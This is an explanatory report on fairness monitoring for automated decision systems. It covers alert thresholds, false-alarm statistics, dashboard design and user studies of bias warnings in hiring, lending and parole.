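When checks use the same decisions, one odd month can push several measures over their limits together. False alarms then come in clusters, but they still average one for every 20 checks.

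The standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of checks, so each of the 20 checks triggers an alert only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. It would also remove the alert in the hiring example. If the true rates were 30% and 21%, a single month's test would detect the difference 17% of the time instead of 54%.

How many alerts are real also depends on how common unfairness is. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 checks, 2% of which involve real unfairness, and its monitor catches 80% of those cases with a 5% false alarm rate:

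Real alerts: 20 × 0.80 = 16

False alarms: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Share of alerts that are real: 16 / 65 = 25%

Assuming that 2% of checks involve real unfairness, three out of four alerts would be false, even though the monitor looks quite accurate. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If 20% of checks involved real unfairness, only one in five alerts would be false. An organisation that has just fixed its system can therefore expect a larger share of false alarms than before, which can add to alert fatigue.

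The ratio rule does worse than this at the invented company. With 200 people per group, its false alarm rate is 15%, and it detects about 78% of months in which the true rates are 30% and 21%. If 2% of months had that gap, only about one alert in ten would be real.

### Monitors that update with every decision

The calculations so far assume one check at the end of each period. FairMon instead recalculates the rates as decisions arrive, so a warning can appear at any time. An engineer can set it to use the entire history or only a sliding window, such as the last 30 days.

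After the first few decisions the rates jump around wildly, so FairMon can smooth them. It pulls each group's rate towards a starting value p with a weight k, in effect adding k imaginary earlier cases:

smoothed rate = (people selected + k × p) / (people counted + k)

Suppose a fair system happens to recommend 15 of 50 people from A and 11 of 50 from B in one week. The unsmoothed ratio is 0.73, which would trigger an alert. Smoothing with a starting value of 30% and a weight of 50 gives rates of 30% and 26%, a ratio of 0.87, which prevents the alert. But in the week of the faulty update, when the system recommended 15 people from A and 6 from B, the same smoothing raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.70, so the alert still appears but the problem looks much milder than it is.

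Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote a rule for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The rule compares the share of each group's reoffenders whom the tool had rated high risk, and allows a difference of at most 0.1 between the highest and lowest groups. To smooth these rates, each group starts with 100 imaginary reoffenders, 50 of them rated high risk. They can carry a lot of weight when there are few real cases. If the tool had rated only five of a group's first 20 real reoffenders high risk, the smoothed rate would be 55 / 120, or 46%, instead of 25%.

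Continuous checking also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the hiring company applied an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%, and testing after every application would raise it further. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by attaching an error bound to the estimate that its monitors produce after each observation. A pointwise bound is reliable at any one moment but not at all moments together, so a uniform bound, which holds throughout the run, is better for software that can issue an alert at any time. The uniform bound is wider, however, so the monitor needs more data before it can report a disparity.

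### A measure without a cut-off

All these measures need a yes-or-no decision, but many systems produce a score, and the disparity can depend on the cutoff someone chooses. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) proposed a measure that compares the scores directly. The software sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal-sized bands, such as tenths, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's within each band. It can do this as soon as the scores exist, without waiting to learn who was qualified.

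Ghosh and colleagues tested it on simulated job seekers, 20,000 a day for three days, with a model that predicted starting salaries. On the second day they added a data fault that erased women's postgraduate degrees, which lowered those women's predicted salaries by $20,000. With a single band, which makes the measure simply the difference between the average predictions for women and men, it went from $156 to −$8,677. (The set-up they describe implies about −$4,000, since only a fifth of the job seekers had such degrees.)

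They then checked whether ordinary limits of 0.8 for the ratio and 0.20 for the gap would have caught the fault. In each row, a predicted salary above the cut-off counts as a good outcome.

| Salary cut-off | Gap on the faulty day | Ratio on the faulty day |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| $100,000 | 0.083 | 0.85 |
| $200,000 | 0.010 | 0.66 |

Only the ratio at the $200,000 cut-off would have triggered an alert. The figures imply that the model put about 3% of men and 2% of women above that cut-off, so the alert would have come from the ratio's sensitivity to small percentages. A gap limit of 0.10 would have missed the fault at every cut-off.

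The experiment makes a good case against relying on one cut-off, but developers still have to choose how large a difference triggers an alert in FairCanary, and no convention comparable to 0.8 exists for a difference in dollars. Like selection rates, the measure cannot distinguish a biased model from a real difference between the groups. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using it alongside measures based on actual outcomes. The only test used synthetic data that the team had generated, and two team members worked for Fiddler, a company that sells model monitoring, during most of the research.

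### Notification settings in a commercial product

DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* describes a form in which the customer selects the protected features, the fairness measure, the favourable outcome and the limit. Two further settings determine how many protected features must be below the limit for the model's status to become "At Risk" (1 by default) or "Failing" (2 by default).

The guide's description of these defaults is ambiguous. It describes each value as a number that triggers a notification "when exceeded". Taken literally, this means that a model that was unfair only to women would trigger no notification, because it would have one feature below the limit, which does not exceed 1. Elsewhere the guide describes the setting as the number required, and counts groups instead of features. A customer can check how the setting works by running the software on a test file with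 one obvious disparity.

The two levels also depend on how many features fail, not how badly they fail. A model with an impact ratio of 0.79 for both age and gender would have a worse status than one that fails only on gender, with a ratio of 0.20.

Only users with the owner role can change the limits, and a change applies to the model's entire history. If an owner lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.7, past months with a ratio of 0.75 will look acceptable on the chart. The organisation needs its own record of which alerts appeared at the time, or it can't tell later whether anyone responded to them.

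Notifications are off until an owner enables them, according to DataRobot's *Configure notifications*, but the software still calculates fairness. Once enabled, they arrive in real time by default, or on the monitoring schedule if the customer prefers, and can go to email, Slack, Microsoft Teams or other software. People whom DataRobot calls consumers have access to a model but never receive fairness notifications, so a caseworker with that role would have to get the information from someone else.

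### Missing groups and late outcomes

None of these settings help unless the software has data on who belongs to which group. ModelOp's monitor requires a column for at least one protected characteristic, and DataRobot's also needs protected features. The EEOC guidelines gave employers a reason to collect such data, because agencies could infer adverse impact if an employer lacked the records and had unusually few workers from a group.

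Voluntary data can mislead if the people who disclose their group differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the 200 applicants from group B state their group, and the system recommends 30 of those 100 but only 12 of the other 100. The dashboard shows a selection rate of 30% for B, the same as for A, and a ratio of 1.00. Across all 200 applicants, B's rate is 21% and the ratio is 0.70.

Guessing people's groups has a different effect. Kaya and Bogers inferred some candidates' gender from their first names, and similar methods exist for ethnicity. If such a method put 20% of each group at the invented company into the other, the measured rates would be:

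Group A: (0.8 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.21) = 0.282

Group B: (0.8 × 0.21) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.228

The ratio would then be 0.81, just above the limit. Random mistakes like these make groups look more alike than they are, so an organisation that relies on guesses should use a stricter limit.

Even with complete data, an alert can miss unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Fiddler gives the example of a system that passes every Black man and every white woman but no Black women or white men. The pass rates are equal by race and by gender, so an alert would appear only if the software compared all four combinations. The EEOC guidelines asked for records by sex and by race or ethnic group but did not list any combinations.

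Checking combinations of characteristics leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. The invented company's 400 monthly applicants would average ten per combination, and a minimum group size of 100 would exclude almost all of the combinations. Even if applicants were evenly spread, the company would have to pool ten months of applicants to reach 100 in every combination. It could instead choose in advance a few combinations where it has some reason to expect a problem, and accept that its monitoring doesn't cover the others.

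Measures that depend on outcomes are also delayed. To calculate true positive rates, DataRobot needs an identifier for each prediction so that it can match the prediction to its outcome later. The COMPAS rule follows each person for two years, so an alert could concern scores from a version of the tool that is no longer in use. The hiring company would wait months to learn how well its new employees perform, and it would never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. An organisation might therefore use selection rates or scores as an early warning and check true positive rates later, at least for the people whose outcomes it knows.

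### What a looser limit misses

An organisation that gets too many alerts may be tempted to loosen the limit that triggers them. Suppose it runs 1,000 monthly checks, each on a different job with 200 applicants per group. In 20 of the checks, the system's true selection rates are 30% for one group and 21% for the other, although the groups are equally well qualified. In the other 980, both rates are 30%.

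| Limit | Unfair months caught | Unfair months missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 4 | 145 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 22 |

Lowering the limit to 0.7 spares the staff about 120 needless investigations, but about six more unfair months go undetected. In each of those months, the system recommends 18 fewer people from group B than it would at group A's rate, so roughly 100 people lose a recommendation without anyone looking into it. The staff will notice the needless investigations, but the applicants are unlikely to know what happened, so complaints will tend to push the limit down.

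A disparity that persists can trigger an alert at a later check. With the limit at 0.7, the system would have about a one in eight chance of going unflagged for three months, compared with about one in 100 at 0.8. Loosening the limit does the most harm when the unfairness is brief or the organisation checks rarely.

In this example, combining two months of data works better than loosening the limit. With 400 people per group and the limit still at 0.8, the false alarm rate falls from 15% to 4%, and the chance of catching the disparity rises from 78% to 86%. The EEOC guidelines likewise suggested looking at a longer period when the numbers were too small to be reliable. But a fault can then continue for up to a month longer before anyone gets an alert.

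## Laying out the dashboard: lists, highlights, colours and summary scores

Once a result crosses the threshold, an operator has to find it on a screen that may hold hundreds of others. The invented company's alert, an impact ratio of 0.70 for group B, could appear in at least five ways:

| Layout | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| List of flagged results | One line for group B's ratio, and nothing about results inside their limits |
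| Full table with highlights | Every group and measure, with the 0.70 in a coloured cell |
| Trend line | The ratio for each month, with a line at 0.80 |
| Traffic-light colours | A red, amber or green mark beside group B |
| Combined score | One figure, such as 85%, that averages several measures |

Most products mix these layouts. DataRobot starts with an inventory of the customer's models, with one column summarising each model's fairness test results. The marks, bars and trend chart for each protected feature appear only when the operator opens a model's Fairness tab. An operator who looks only at the inventory would see that a model had failed a test, but not which group was affected or by how much.

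There is little evidence about which layout works best. Law and colleagues compared a list against highlights, but most other designs have either been tested without a comparison or not been tested with users.

### A list or a full table

Law and colleagues ran a lab study with 16 people who trained machine learning models at a large technology company. Only six had ever checked one of their own models for bias. Each participant acted as a consultant auditing two models that graded employees, using a different screen for each. The researchers varied which screen came first.

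The highlights screen had a panel for each combination of gender and ethnicity, showing all ten performance measures and some figures about the training data. Pale yellow marked any measure that differed significantly from the figure for everyone outside the group. In one example, the model gave the top grade to none of the Hispanic men who deserved it, compared with 85% of the other employees who deserved it.

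The list screen showed only the flagged results, each with a short description, sorted by type and by the size of the difference. Clicking a group's name opened a panel with all the measures for that group, and the researchers made sure participants knew this.

Both screens had 12 flagged results. Participants had up to ten minutes on each screen to bookmark anything they wanted to investigate further, whether or not the software had flagged it.

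| Average per participant | List | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged results chosen | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Unflagged results chosen | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Share of choices that were flagged | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| Minutes spent | 6.58 | 7.73 |

The differences in unflagged results and in the share of flagged choices were statistically significant. The difference in time was not, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a real saving of about a minute. Eight participants preferred the list, seven preferred the highlights and one was neutral. Some found the full panels overwhelming, while others liked having everything there to compare.

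People looked at a narrower range of results when they had the list, even though the other results were one click away. Those who chose unflagged results gave sensible reasons. Some picked extreme values, such as a false positive rate of 100%, which a significance test can leave unflagged when a group is small. One participant looked for employees wrongly given the lowest grade, because that error could do the most harm. Another noticed low accuracy for a group that was rare in the training data.

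The highlights affected some participants more than others. The average number of unflagged choices was 2.25, but the standard deviation was larger, at 2.89, so a few participants probably made many such choices while others made none or almost none.

The study had no correct answers, so we can't know whether the additional choices were good. Someone who bookmarked five unflagged results may have found five problems the software missed or created five needless investigations. Participants also skipped about four of the 12 flagged results with the list and about five with the highlights. Some of those decisions may have been right, because a 0.05 significance threshold produces some false alarms.

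Law and colleagues propose choosing a layout according to how many results there are to review and how important it is to find every problem:

| | Few results | Many results |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing a problem is tolerable** | Either layout | List |
| **Missing a problem is serious** | Highlights | No established answer |

They give mortgage lending as an example where a missed bias could break the law, and a small school's marking software as one where a missed bias would matter less. Their rule is advice based on the experiment. The study did not test the rule, because it did not vary the number of results or how serious it would be to miss one.

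Fairness monitoring in hiring often falls into the bottom right cell, because there are many groups and measures and people can lose out on jobs if a problem is missed. For such cases, Law and colleagues suggest a mixed design that shows all flagged results and the most important unflagged ones, and hides the rest.

The invented company could use this design by always showing the impact ratio and the true positive rate gap together. A list of only the flagged results would include the ratio of 0.70 but leave out the gap of zero, which is within its limit. The operator would then miss the main evidence that the system might not be passing over qualified people in group B more often than in group A.

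### Trend lines

A single month's figure doesn't show when a problem started. If the impact ratio was 0.85 for five months and then fell to 0.70, an engineer would first check what changed that month. If it fell by a few hundredths every month, a gradual change in the applicants or the jobs would be a more likely cause.

A trend line for the ratio alone can still mislead. Suppose the company's selection rate for group A falls from 30% to 25% while B's stays at 21%. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.84 and the alert disappears, although nobody in group B is better off. Baumeister and colleagues avoid this problem in their display of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, by plotting each group's true positive rate in one chart and the largest difference between groups in another. They keep the instructions for drawing the charts in the same file as the fairness rule, which helps keep the two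 consistent. They did not test the display with users.

Changing a limit can also leave a chart without its earlier data. According to Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias*, customers can't edit a fairness measure after they create it. To change the limit, they have to copy the measure, and the copy doesn't include the original's history. An operator who looks only at the new chart could mistake an old problem for a recent one.

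Trend lines can also help developers before a system is in use. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) extends TensorBoard, a widely used program for following a model's training. It plots accuracy, training settings and differences between groups on the same timeline. When a developer selects a period or a group in one chart, the matching parts of the other charts are highlighted.

Chen and Grant demonstrated it on a model that detects objects in images of roads. The model scored 85.2% overall on a standard accuracy measure, but 94.8% for men in daylight and 59.3% for women at night. The gap was visible early in training, after about 20 passes through the data. They then increased a penalty for unequal performance and adjusted the training images, which reduced the gap from about 35 percentage points to 18 and lowered the overall score to 83.1%.

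The groups in that comparison differ in both gender and lighting, so much of the gap could come from darkness, which makes everyone harder to detect. Developers would need the figures for women in daylight and men at night to separate the two effects, so a screen that highlights only the best and worst groups can mislead them about the cause.

InsightBoard also has a radar chart, which plots each group's score along a different spoke and joins the points into a polygon. Chen and Grant suggest comparing the polygons' areas to judge how equitable different models are, but area is a poor guide to equality. With four groups on evenly spaced spokes, the area is:

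½ × (first score + third score) × (second score + fourth score)

A model that scores 75 for each of four groups covers an area of ½ × 150 × 150 = 11,250 on a radar chart. A model that scores 90, 90, 60 and 60, in that order around the chart, covers the same area. A bar chart would make the difference between them obvious.

Chen and Grant have not yet tested whether any of these charts help people, but they list suitable tasks for a future user study, including finding the worst-treated group and explaining a trade-off.

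### Colour

DataRobot uses a blue bar for a group above the fairness threshold, a red bar for a group below it and a grey bar for a group with too little data. On the invented company's chart, group A would have a blue bar at 1.00 and group B a red bar at 0.70, with a line marking the threshold at 0.80. If the operator switched to absolute values, the bars would be at 0.30 and 0.21. The line would disappear, because the threshold applies only to the relative scores, and the chart would no longer show why group B's bar is red.

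People with the most common forms of colour blindness can tell blue from red more easily than green from red. Colour shouldn't be the only signal, though, since some people will see a black-and-white printout or not know what the colours mean. IBM adds a triangle with an exclamation mark beside a feature that has triggered an alert. A text label such as "below limit" would be clearer. "Fair" would be a bad label for a blue bar, because the system may fail on another measure.

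A single shade of red also doesn't show how large a disparity is. Arize uses darker shades for greater bias, which helps an operator decide where to look first. But exact values are hard to judge from a shade, so the dashboard should show the number too.

Colours become confusing when they have several meanings. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built FairHIL, a prototype for investigating the fairness of loan decisions. Its main display is a network of the applicants' characteristics, with lines showing how they influence one another and the final decision. Gold marks sensitive characteristics such as gender, and a user can turn any characteristic red to mark it as possibly unfair. But red also marks rejected applications in one part of the screen and details that count against an applicant in another, so someone could easily mistake an ordinary rejection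 for a fairness problem.

Nakao and colleagues tried the prototype with eight loan officers and nine data scientists from an Italian bank, who thought aloud as they used it. All nine data scientists and six of the loan officers spoke positively about the highlighting of sensitive characteristics. However, half of the loan officers struggled with the idea of a sensitive characteristic, often taking it to mean anything that mattered to the decision. The gold highlighting may therefore have drawn their attention without them understanding its purpose. The researchers chose not to measure whether people completed tasks successfully, because they considered fairness too subjective, so the study shows what people liked and found confusing but not what they got right.

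FairAware, the hiring dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built, originally had small coloured scales that showed how good or bad each value was. In the design interviews, two of five people did not notice the scales at first and two others wanted them more visible. The researchers then gave each result a green, orange or red background. Everyone in the main study saw the new colours, so we can't tell from that study whether the change helped.

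### One combined score

FairAware also combines four measures into an overall fairness score. They are difficult to compare directly because a fair system would have a high value on some and a value of zero on others:

| Name on the dashboard | What it measures | Value if the system is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | A group's rate of job suggestions compared with the average | 0 |
| Impact ratio | A group's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate | 100% |
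| Consistency | How often similar candidates get the same result | 100% |
| What-if fairness | How often changing only a sensitive trait, such as gender, would change the result | 0 |

Three of the five people in the design interviews found the measures' different scales confusing. The dashboard converts each measure to a common scale where higher is better, multiplies it by a weight the user chooses and adds up the results. A single score is easy to sort and compare, but it can hide a serious failure on one measure.

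Suppose the invented company combined its two measures in this way. It might give group B 70 points for the impact ratio of 0.70 and 100 points for having no true positive rate gap. With equal weights, the overall score is:

(0.5 × 70) + (0.5 × 100) = 85

If the company treats anything above 80 as green, the alert disappears. The score falls below 80 only if the impact ratio has more than two thirds of the weight. Two managers with different priorities could therefore see different colours for the same month, and a manager who disliked the alert could remove it by moving a slider. If a company uses a combined score, it should fix the weights in advance and let any single failed measure trigger an alert regardless of the total.

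People can also misunderstand the score. One person in the FairAware interviews wondered whether 77% meant the system treated 77 out of 100 people fairly. Another thought the individual measures should stay on the main screen, because users might not click through to them.

Averages across jobs can hide problems too. The dashboard that He and colleagues built for a large job platform lets users compare single vacancies, job titles, companies and the platform as a whole. The researchers recommend two kinds of average, one that gives more weight to jobs with more applicants and one that counts every job equally. Suppose a company has one large job with 900 applicants and no gap between groups, and five small jobs with 20 applicants each, where the selection rate for group B is 20 percentage points lower than for A:

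Weighted by applicants: (900 × 0 + 100 × 20) / 1,000 = 2 points

Every job counted equally: (0 + 5 × 20) / 6 = 16.7 points

The first average makes the problem look trivial, while the second suggests a problem in several jobs. Neither would help if one job favoured group A by 20 points and another job of the same size favoured group B by 20, because both averages would be zero. The operator needs to see each job separately to notice these gaps.

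### What people understood from FairAware

The main FairAware study is the most detailed test of whether people without technical training can read a fairness dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers online. Participants followed a tutorial of about nine minutes, took a test on the dashboard and its measures, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, and then took the test again. The data were synthetic, with disadvantages built in for women, older candidates and people who did not speak the local language.

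In the first task, participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that experienced the most bias. The dashboard's home page displayed the three groups with the worst overall scores and let users look up others. Forty-two people named the right group and 28 did not. Of those 28, 14 gave unclear answers, often naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and only four clearly picked a wrong group. The other ten answers were mostly too vague to mark as correct. Some of the failures may therefore have come from how people answered, not from misreading the screen.

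A correct answer mainly showed that someone could read the dashboard. Changing the weights could change the scores, so the researchers had to allow for any changes when marking the task.

Understanding improved only slightly, despite the 42 correct answers. The median test score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a gain of less than half a mark out of 12.5. The increase was statistically significant for the whole sample, but there was no control group that took the test twice without using the dashboard, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions again. Human resources employees did no better overall than job seekers.

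Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the right group, but test scores did not predict who would find it. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people need more time with such a tool, and suggest several short sessions instead of one long one. That is plausible, but the study did not assign people to spend more or less time. More careful participants may have both worked longer and given better answers, in which case making hurried employees spend longer on the page would do little to improve their answers.

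How well participants thought they understood the tool was only weakly related to their test scores (a correlation of 0.26). It was more strongly related to how comfortable they already felt with fairness measures (0.51). A company that asks its staff whether they understand the dashboard may therefore learn mostly who feels comfortable with the subject.

Someone who can find the worst-treated group without understanding the measure could still pass an alert to the right person, but would be poorly equipped to choose between measures or decide on a remedy. The study did not test either of those decisions, and participants' judgments did not affect real applicants.

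### Showing how many people are in each group

An early version of FairAware displayed a warning when a group was too small for reliable results, but still showed the results. In the design interviews, three of five people recognised the problem, while the other two began interpreting the figures as usual. The finished version therefore hides those figures and shows only the group's name, its size and the label "not enough data".

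The researchers made four other changes after the pilot:

- They explained the combined score more clearly.
- They moved the controls for changing weights to a separate page.
- They added the traffic-light backgrounds.
- They used groups of unequal size in the worked examples, because someone had misunderstood a calculation.

Hiding the numbers prevents misreading, but it can hide a real disparity. In an example from DataRobot, a dataset has 10,000 men and 100 women, and the software labels the women as having insufficient data. If the system had selected 3,000 of the men and ten of the women, their selection rates would be 30% and 10%. That difference would be very unlikely to occur by chance, yet the women's bar would be grey. Operators should treat grey as "unknown", and someone should check those groups by hand or combine several months of data.

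Dashboards should show group sizes by default. DataRobot shows them only when the user hovers over a bar, so an operator who doesn't hover can't tell whether a red bar represents 150 people or 15,000. In FairHIL, each combination of characteristics has a card with the number of applications and the acceptance rate. One data scientist said it was useful to see the number of people in each age band.

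FairHIL sorts its cards from lowest to highest acceptance rate, which can push small groups to the top. A group with three applicants and no acceptances would come before one with 500 applicants and a 20% acceptance rate, although the larger group's rate is much stronger evidence of a problem. Nakao and colleagues mention a minimum group size as a possible addition.

He and colleagues recommend adding a margin of error to each result. Their formula gives a 95% range of 24% to 36% for group A's selection rate at the invented company and 15% to 27% for B's. Because the ranges overlap, an operator might conclude that there is no real difference, although the ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.04. It would be better to show one range for the difference, which is about 0.5 to 17.5 percentage points. That range excludes zero and shows how uncertain the size of the gap is.

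### Words beside the number

Even specialists can mix up whether a high score on a fairness metric is good or bad. Verheyden and colleagues use the usual definition of the impact ratio, in which a high value means more equal rates. But in their discussion they call it a mistake to believe that a high ratio means a fair algorithm, and say that it "actually indicates the opposite". This is probably a slip, but a busy operator could easily make the same one.

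Automatically generated explanations can have this problem too. In an example from Red Hat, the software describes men's chance of a favourable prediction as "-0.296764 percentage points lower" than everyone else's. The minus sign and the word "lower" cancel out, so men's chance was slightly higher, but many readers would assume the reverse. "Men received a favourable prediction 0.3 percentage points more often" would be much easier to understand.

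The bank staff who tried FairHIL wanted more help deciding when a measure indicated unfairness, and Nakao and colleagues recommend building that guidance into the charts. A brief note may not be enough, because one about the 80% rule confused two of the five people in the FairAware interviews. The researchers planned to remove the note and rely on the colours. A short explanation of what the 80% limit means might have worked better, but they did not compare the two options.

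The invented company's alert could read:

> **Group B is below the limit.** The system recommended 42 of 200 applicants (21%) in group B and 60 of 200 (30%) in group A. This gives an impact ratio of 0.70, where 1.00 means equal rates. We investigate any ratio below 0.80. Among applicants assessed as qualified, the system recommended 60% in both groups.

This version has a text label as well as any colour, gives the group sizes, shows which direction is good and includes the unflagged measure most relevant to the alert. The studies support these choices indirectly, through the mistakes people made and the things they asked for, but nobody has tested this wording against a plain red 0.70.

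Explanations should also stay available after the tutorial because users have asked for this, though there is no evidence yet that it improves their understanding. In the FairAware study, 28 of the 70 participants named the page explaining the measures as one of the most helpful parts, and some said they had to return to it several times. But these participants scored no higher on the test than everyone else (45.0% against 45.3%).

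Verheyden and colleagues also recommend short comprehension checks during normal use. A pop-up might ask whether the fairness score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance worsened, and offer an explanation to anyone who got it wrong. They did not try out such checks, but their test results give some idea of how well a single question might work.

One multiple-choice question asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. The correct answer was that the less privileged group gets suggestions at 75% of the privileged group's rate, for example 7.5% of women compared with 10% of men. Another question asked participants to explain the measure in their own words. After using the dashboard, they did as follows:

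| | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer (43 people) | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| Did not choose it (27 people) | 8 | 5 | 14 |

A company that used the multiple-choice question to decide who could handle alerts would have approved 16 people who could not explain the measure and turned away eight who could. Some people may not have wanted to write an explanation, so the table may understate what they knew. Even so, one quick question is better for deciding who gets further explanation than for deciding who is competent. It would be more useful to show operators an actual alert, such as the one above, and ask what they can and cannot conclude from it about group B.

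## Putting a bias warning beside an individual decision

The invented company could also show caseworkers the 0.70 beside each application from group B. Caseworkers would then see the warning while making each decision, but they would have to work out what a figure about 400 applicants means for one of them.

### Court warnings about risk scores

Wisconsin courts have had a warning of this kind since 2016. Judges there may see a score from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, when they sentence someone. The state's Supreme Court allowed this in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but required written warnings about the tool's limitations to accompany the scores, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). One warning is that studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads it learns that there may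 be a group pattern, but not how large it is or whether this defendant's score is too high.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Neither simpler language nor telling people that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made a difference.

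The researchers then added feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the advice less often, but they became less willing to follow it when it was closer to the truth, so the stronger warning did harm. The court's warnings cover several limitations of the tool, so the study did not isolate the effect of a bias warning, and judges may behave differently from jurors. Even so, a warning may change what people believe without changing their decisions, or may lead them to reject advice they should have followed.

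### The parole experiment

In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, the warning was a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The 48 participants, all non-experts from the United States, each made 8 decisions on their own, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

The prisoners' profiles came from COMPAS records. The researchers gave the same set of criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so every group had the same share of people who later reoffended. A participant who consistently treated one group more harshly therefore could not justify it by that group's criminal histories. The researchers also added names and photographs to make the cases more realistic.

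A red dashed line on the chart showed the size and direction of the AI's overall bias, defined as the difference between ethnic groups in how often the AI was right when it recommended denying parole. A horizontal bar for each characteristic showed how much it contributed, and a pop-up described the consequences. People in the pilot understood the line and the bars but struggled with the pop-up, so the researchers made a short introductory video.

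The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that it was right half the time for every group, and they generated the bias charts with random numbers. Half of the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias, whatever the quality of the advice beside them. Participants therefore gained nothing by trusting the AI more when the chart showed little bias. The experiment could detect a change in behaviour, but not whether people can use such a chart to tell good advice from bad.

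For each participant, the researchers compared results for men with results for women, and results for Black prisoners with results for white ones. They ignored the direction of the difference, because opposite biases in different participants would otherwise cancel out. The average gaps narrowed on every measure:

| Average gap, in percentage points | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
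|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Share denied parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Share denied parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |

Daish and colleagues tested ten gaps, and seven differed significantly between conditions after they corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that the chart led people to decide more fairly.

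The other results are less encouraging. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They correctly identified how much bias the chart showed 65% of the time, and which group the bias disadvantaged 60% of the time. Someone who misreads the direction of the bias, as participants did in two cases out of five, will add to the unfairness if they try to compensate. Daish and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as a high degree of understanding.

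The chart also made the screen harder to use. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the screen 75.8 on average when they worked alone, 72.8 with the AI's advice and 65.2 with both the advice and the chart.

### Gaps that shrink as decisions increase

The gap may have narrowed simply because participants made more decisions, rather than because they behaved more fairly. They made twice as many decisions with AI advice as they did alone, and twice as many again with the chart. An average gap of this kind shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased in any condition.

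Each person working alone judged only four men and four women. Someone who judged three of the men and two of the women correctly had an accuracy gap of 25 points, which one more correct answer about a woman would have removed. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance gaps favoring men and chance gaps favoring women both added to the average instead of canceling out.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate, although the following calculation is new and does not come from the study. Suppose every participant is right 60% of the time, which is close to the real figure in all three conditions, and has no bias. With m decisions about each group, the average gap is roughly:

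√(2/π) × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m)

The second square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two accuracy rates, and the first converts it into an average size. With 4, 8 and 16 decisions per group, the formula gives 28, 20 and 14 points. An exact calculation, which counts every combination of right and wrong answers, gives slightly lower figures:

| Average accuracy gap, in points | Alone (8 decisions) | AI advice (16) | AI advice and bias chart (32) |
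|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from chance, with no bias | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Reported, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Reported, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Participants with no bias would have produced almost the same narrowing. The reported gaps are slightly smaller than the chance figures, probably because some cases were easier than others. Each group contained the same mix of people who reoffended and people who didn't. If participants judged 80% of one kind correctly and 40% of the other, they would still average 60%, but the chance gaps would fall to about 24, 17 and 12 points.

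The gap between men and women narrowed about as much as the gap between Black and white prisoners, although the chart concerned only ethnicity and nobody had told participants that the AI might be unfair to either sex. This is another sign that the chart may not have caused the narrowing. A warning about ethnic bias might make people more careful in general, but chance could also have narrowed both gaps equally.

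Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment. They report that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. They could settle the question with the data from the experiment, either by drawing eight balanced decisions per participant from each condition and comparing the resulting gaps, or by comparing the 16 decisions made beside a high-bias chart with the 16 made beside a low-bias one.

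Chance explains one result less well. The racial gap in wrongly denied parole fell from 39.6 points when participants worked alone to 19.8 when they had AI advice without the chart, whereas chance would predict a fall of only about 30%. Even if that drop is real, the chart did not cause it, and the gap fell only to 17.0 points when participants had the chart as well. The starting figure is also very imprecise, because each participant working alone judged only two non-reoffenders of each race.

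The number of decisions may also have affected the study's main finding on performance. On average, 45% of the prisoners a participant kept in prison later reoffended when the participant worked alone, compared with 53% with AI advice and 63% with the chart. But half of the prisoners reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials, taken together, must have been correct. The average could still fall below half if participants who denied nobody parole were counted as 0%, and a participant is much more likely to deny nobody in eight decisions than in 32.

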